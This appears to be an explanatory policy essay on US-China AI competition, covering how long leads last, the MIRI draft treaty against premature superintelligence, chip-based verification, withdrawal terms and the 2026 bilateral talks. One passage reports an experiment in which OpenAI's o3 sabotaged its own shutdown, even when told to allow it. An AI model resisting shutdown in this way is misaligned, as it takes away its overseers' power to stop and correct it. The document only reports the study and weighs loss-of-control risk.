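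Abiri argues that no lead in AI will last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures are old and probably exaggerate how far China caught up. The gap between two models has to shrink as both approach the highest possible score, even if one is still much better at harder work.

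His explanation for the narrowing is more persuasive than the scores. Knowledge about AI spreads through published research, open models, theft and researchers who change jobs. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance also fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so a follower can soon afford what only the leader could afford before.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) adds that a leader can help its rivals just by succeeding. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release proved that a model could solve harder problems by spending more time on them. Competitors then knew what to work on, and DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later.

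Rivals can also copy a model without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. Arbel and Tokson report that the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models. Each account exchanged fewer than 700 messages on average, so each might have looked like an ordinary customer's. A company can prevent distillation by keeping a model to itself, but then it can't make money by selling access.

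Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where a few countries have stayed ahead. Those leads depend on factories, large investments and practical skill that engineers cannot easily write down. The American lead in AI is partly similar, because it depends on chips and data centres as well as ideas. Abiri's argument therefore applies more strongly to any particular model than to the industry that produces it.

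A short lead could still be valuable if AI began to speed up AI research. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its systems become good enough to make research five times faster. By the time the follower's systems reach the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 35 months at the old speed. If the follower then also speeds up fivefold, it is still seven months behind, but the difference between their systems is five times as large as before. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up all later military innovation as well, so a leader's brief advantage might become lasting.

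The size of the effect depends on what slows research down. If a shortage of chips or electricity held the increase to twofold, the same seven months would equal only 14 months of progress at the earlier rate. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead, because returns to new technology usually diminish and because hardware and power would become the main limits. China has the advantage in power because it has been adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, which has the advantage in chips. Export controls would therefore be most valuable if these were the main limits. But if the follower stole the leader's improved system, it would gain the whole 35 months at once.

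If Abiri is right, the United States would lose little by agreeing to limits, because its lead would soon disappear without them. A regime that tried to reserve advanced models for a few states would achieve little, since the models would spread anyway. If instead a short lead could become decisive, keeping advanced models from other states would be much more valuable to the United States and much more threatening to China. Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to steal the leading system or attack the project before it was finished.

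Because of these risks, chips are better to control than finished models, and terrorists and small states are better targets than China. A government can trace a shipment of thousands of chips more easily than a copied file, and a group without a large data centre cannot train a frontier model even if it knows how. But such a group may soon be able to run a published model. To keep dangerous abilities from these groups for more than a few months, the states whose companies build the best models would also have to stop those companies from publishing the weights. China would have to agree, because several of the companies that might publish weights are Chinese.

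## An AI agreement that binds the United States and China alike

Rules that keep AI from other states would leave the United States and China free to race each other. The most detailed proposal for stopping both countries is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published it in November 2025. They think developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before building it. They also accept that neither government would sign such a treaty today.

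### What the draft treaty would require

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first two members. Any new decision would need both votes, and either country could veto proposals from the treaty's technical staff, so either could block a loosening of the rules. In an emergency, the head of that staff could change a limit alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

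The main limits apply to training, which Scher and colleagues measure by counting the arithmetic operations it takes.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed this ceiling by mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3, whose training used about three times as many operations. Developers could keep running those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. The ceiling is low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

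For that reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Specialised work, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into sites that they declare and open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

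States that stay outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues think these rules are essential. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. The council could call for sanctions against a state that kept trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing a data centre.

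The United States and China would be much harder to punish than the other members. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council ordering a surprise inspection, but the order needs both of their votes, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union had the same protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that remained suspicious could still take protective action alone, and the other members promise in advance not to treat such action as a provocation. But Acheson objected to the Baruch Plan because punishing a great power could mean war whatever the treaty's terms, and that objection applies here too.

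### Ceilings, freezes and ratios

The form of a common limit strongly affects whether it helps the leading state. The table assumes that the United States starts seven months ahead and that both countries advance at the same pace until a limit stops them.

| Rule | American lead after 7 months | American lead after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7 months | 7 months |
| Ceiling at the present American level | None | None |
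| Ceiling one year above the present American level | 7 months | None |
| Freeze on both countries | 7 months | 7 months |

A ceiling set above the leader's current level lets the follower catch up, because the leader reaches it first and then has to wait. A higher ceiling only delays this. A freeze keeps the lead as it is. Whether that is a relative gain for the United States depends on what would have happened without the freeze. If Chinese companies would soon have caught up by copying, a freeze preserves a lead that the United States was about to lose. If American systems would soon have begun to speed up research, the United States gives up the much larger lead it would have gained.

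A fixed ratio allows progress to continue while giving the leader more computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. If this continues and both countries have equally good algorithms, an American limit 1.9 times the Chinese one would preserve a seven-month lead, since Chinese developers would need seven months of algorithmic progress to make up the difference. The ratio of five to three that Japan accepted in 1922 would preserve a lead of between five and six months.

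These figures are rough. By the same arithmetic, the tenfold American advantage in total computing capacity should amount to a lead of about two years. Companies evidently use much of that capacity for purposes other than training their best models. China would also have little reason to accept a lower limit unless, like Japan, it expected to do even worse in a race.

The draft treaty combines several forms of limit, and they affect the American lead differently.

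| Subject | Rule in the draft | Probable effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | Common ceiling below the best existing models | Little change, since neither country can train a better one |
| Existing models | Each country may go on running its own | Preserves it, except where anyone can download the model |
| Research on algorithms | Freeze | Preserves it if both countries comply |
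| AI chips | No ratio, and sales between members normally go ahead | Reduces it |
| Chipmaking machines | Sales need the consent of both council members | Lets Washington protect it |

A ceiling that applies to both states usually helps the follower, but this one is so low that it works more like a freeze. Even so, Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", though this is more true of chips than of models. As a member, China could normally buy the chips that American export controls now restrict. It could use them only for permitted work, but it would still have them if the treaty collapsed.

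In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke examines a simpler agreement that would cap the computing power used in training but not restrict research. He points out that such a cap would not stop progress, because algorithms and data would keep improving. This agreement would probably be worse for the United States than the full draft. American developers could no longer use their larger supply of chips to train larger models, while Chinese developers could keep learning from published research and from American models. Finke expects governments to raise the cap in steps. After each step, the country with more spare chips could reach the new cap first, so the United States might regain a lead for a few months at a time.

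### Counting chips

Inspectors could count AI chips because few companies design them, make them or supply their special memory. A large data centre is also hard to hide. One H100 chip uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 use as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat.

The table shows how long Scher and colleagues calculate each site would need to reach the banned level of training, and how easily they think anyone could find the site. The power figures cover only the chips.

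| H100 chips at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Low |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Very low |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore exceed the ceiling in less than two weeks. But a government that wanted to overtake its rival would need to go far beyond it. A training run 100 times the ceiling would take the same site more than three years, while a site with 10,000 chips could finish it in about four months. Inspectors could miss some small sites, but they would need to be confident that no hidden site had several thousand chips and that nobody was linking many small ones.

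The main difficulty is chips that have already left the legal market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least ten hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. China also makes some AI chips of its own, which American officials cannot check against Nvidia's sales records. The treaty would rely on Chinese records, interviews, whistleblowers and spies to find these chips.

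Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. They could watch power use, install cameras and repeat some of the operator's declared work. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace most visits, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take two to five years to develop.

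It is harder to tell whether someone is using a finished model dangerously. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to help build superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That judgement soon became dated. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The more capable models are when a treaty takes effect, the more closely inspectors would have to watch how people use them.

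### Hidden research and exposed secrets

Algorithms are much easier to hide than data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these staff, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. This might reveal a large secret project, but a few researchers with ordinary computers could still go unnoticed, particularly if their approach needs few chips.

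Their discoveries would also undermine the limits on chips. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a developer could get the same result with a twenty-seventh of the computing power. A group of 16 chips, which the treaty would leave unmonitored, could then do in about a month what takes two years now. A single discovery can bring much of that progress at once. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

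Inspection would also expose a lot about the inspected country. Every 90 days, each member would hand over an updated list of its large groups of chips, with their locations, numbers and connections. The technical staff would pass everything they learned to Washington and Beijing. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe here, because the data centres to be counted would also be the most valuable targets.

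American companies would also have more technical secrets to lose. For every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must show its code and data to the treaty's staff. Inspectors are not allowed to take the data away, but they can remember what they see. The list of approved methods reduces this risk somewhat, since developers would mostly use techniques both governments already know. But a company with a better secret method would have to reveal it for approval or stop using it in runs of that size.

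The draft permits lighter inspections at intelligence and military sites, with more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Both governments would want that exception, but each would worry about what the other was using it to hide.

### Why limits on AI cost more than limits on warheads

A government that retires a warhead saves money on upkeep and gives up no commercial product, but if it stops companies from training better models, it gives up new products and perhaps faster economic growth. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in growth.

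Suppose better AI would add one per cent to a country's annual output in the first year, two per cent in the second, and so on. Five years without it would cost a total of 15 per cent of one year's output. Limits on warheads have never cost a country anything close to that. The example probably overstates the loss, because it assumes that existing models would add nothing, even though companies would still be learning how to use them.

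The leader would probably lose more than the follower, because its companies have invested more and expect to sell more. But as long as neither country could train better models, those companies' existing models would stay ahead of Chinese ones. A freeze would therefore protect their market from new rivals, though not from free models that anyone can already download.

A limit on civilian technology also brings foreign inspectors into private businesses. Scher and colleagues point out that American law already puts private companies under constant inspection, with government inspectors in nuclear power stations and slaughterhouses. Those inspectors, however, work for the American government rather than a foreign one such as China's. If the United States took control of privately owned chips, the Constitution would probably require it to compensate the owners.

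These costs would last as long as the treaty, giving companies a reason to lobby against it every year. Warhead limits rarely face opponents with so much to gain from ending them.

### How long the limits last and how a country could leave

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until superintelligence is safe to build, which could take decades. Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end.

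None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed set conditions for deciding that its goal had been achieved and its limits could end. Their exit terms mostly covered members that wanted to leave early. He found it hard to write conditions for AI that were both accurate and easy to check. A fixed end date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Companies could also spend the last year before that date preparing to race, and the leader, with more chips and researchers, would be well placed to do so. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict.

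The two proposals also treat withdrawal differently. Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He has in mind a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would prefer no withdrawal clause.

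Scher and colleagues would require a country leaving the agreement to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The rule is the same for everyone, but the United States would lose far more than China because it has far more chips. It also seems unlikely that a great power leaving to build advanced AI would first hand over the equipment it needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme.

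A country that gave proper notice of withdrawal would not threaten the leader much. If China announced its departure and the United States prepared to resume as well, China would still start about seven months behind. A country that used its declared chips without notice would be more dangerous. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 100 times the ceiling in about 12 days, which leaves other governments little time to do more than protest or attack. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could shut down the other's chips. This would make breakout much harder, but each government would have to trust the other not to use its switch in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

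### Whether China would comply

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue against any such agreement. They say that treaties become enforceable law in the United States, so American companies would have to comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with German cheating after the First World War and Soviet cheating during the Cold War. They also argue that China is behind in models and chips, and would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

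They do not think inspection could solve the problem. A model that writes legal documents can also help a criminal write fraudulent emails, and the two uses do not differ in anything an inspector could count. They conclude that the United States should keep chips, software and expertise from China and its partners, and advance as fast as it can. According to a footnote, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the section containing the argument about inspection, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

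Their second objection depends on the first. A common ceiling may let China catch up even if everyone complies, but a freeze would let it catch up only if it secretly continued. The table shows what would happen if the United States stopped completely while seven months ahead and China secretly continued at a fraction of its normal speed.

| Speed of secret Chinese progress | Time until China catches up |
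|---|---|
| Half the normal speed | 14 months |
| One-third | 21 months |
| One-fifth | 35 months |
| One-tenth | 70 months |

Under a five-year agreement, the United States would stay ahead even if China cheated, as long as inspection held China's secret progress below about 12 per cent of the normal speed. Under a treaty without an end date, even slow cheating would eventually close the gap, so a leader worried about compliance has a good reason to prefer a fixed term.

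Secret research makes even the 12 per cent target hard to meet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. Combined with the threefold annual gain from algorithms, this suggests that algorithms account for roughly two-fifths of progress. A country that hid all its research but used no extra computing power might therefore advance at two-fifths of the normal speed and catch up in about a year and a half. But its researchers would need chips for large experiments, which would slow them down or expose them. Turning their discoveries into a leading model would also require a large training run, which inspectors have a better chance of noticing. The greatest threat to the United States would be a country that did its research in secret and then broke out of the agreement with better algorithms.

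The historical record supports Dodge and Hochberg less fully than they suggest. The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, but the best nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. Closed governments cheat more easily when nobody can check. An AI treaty would fall between those cases, because inspectors could find large data centres more reliably than research.

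Dodge and Hochberg also rely on controls that resemble the ones they reject. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them from China, some of the same records could help verify an agreement. The tasks differ because export controls work through the seller, while an agreement requires inspectors inside China. But export controls are evaded too. Dodge and Hochberg mention a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted chips, and Chinese organisations that sought to use such chips over the internet. They also think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the answers of Western models. If so, the United States would also help China by advancing as fast as possible.

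The weakest part of Dodge and Hochberg's case is its baseline, an unrestricted race, because they do not count losing control of AI among the dangers of racing. Yet they report an experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in seven runs. They take this seriously enough to say that models may be developing "a mind of their own". A leader who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can reasonably follow their advice. One who thinks it is a substantial risk has to weigh the harm from Chinese cheating against the harm from an unrestricted race, and might accept some cheating.

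China's leaders would face the same choice. If they came to fear superintelligence as Scher and colleagues do, they would have little reason to build it in secret. If they did not, they might still sign to get cheaper access to chips and slow a rival. The United States could not tell from a signature alone which was true, so it should not agree to stop its own research before it has seen inspections work in China.

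### The talks of 2026

The agreements that the two governments have reached are much more modest. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced talks on best practices for AI, partly to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu 2026) quotes him as saying that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite conclusion from the American lead, which they see as a reason not to negotiate limits, although Bessent was proposing only talks.

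When Trump and Xi agreed on the AI incident channel in September, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House account that CBS News reported. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains that Trump and his officials use the term for artificial intelligence in general, so a dialogue on superintelligence may not be about systems that exceed the best humans.

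The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in prepared remarks on 10 November, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that the work had begun.

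Trump and Xi reached their agreement on military uses of AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On the same day, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

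Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel limits AI development. Bessent's description includes no ceiling on training, count of chips or inspections. The United States gains a little protection against accidents and misunderstandings and gives up almost nothing. Sharing testing methods could reveal something about what American models can do, but much less than the draft treaty's inspections would.

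Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments could work up to their treaty in stages. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration. Their governments would then set up secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on the most powerful AI systems, and give advance notice of large training runs. Limits would come only after that. The talks resemble parts of the first two stages. An exchange of reports or notices would be the first real test of whether Beijing would reveal anything useful, and Washington would learn the result before giving up any of its lead.

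Competition over chips could stop the talks well before then. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.
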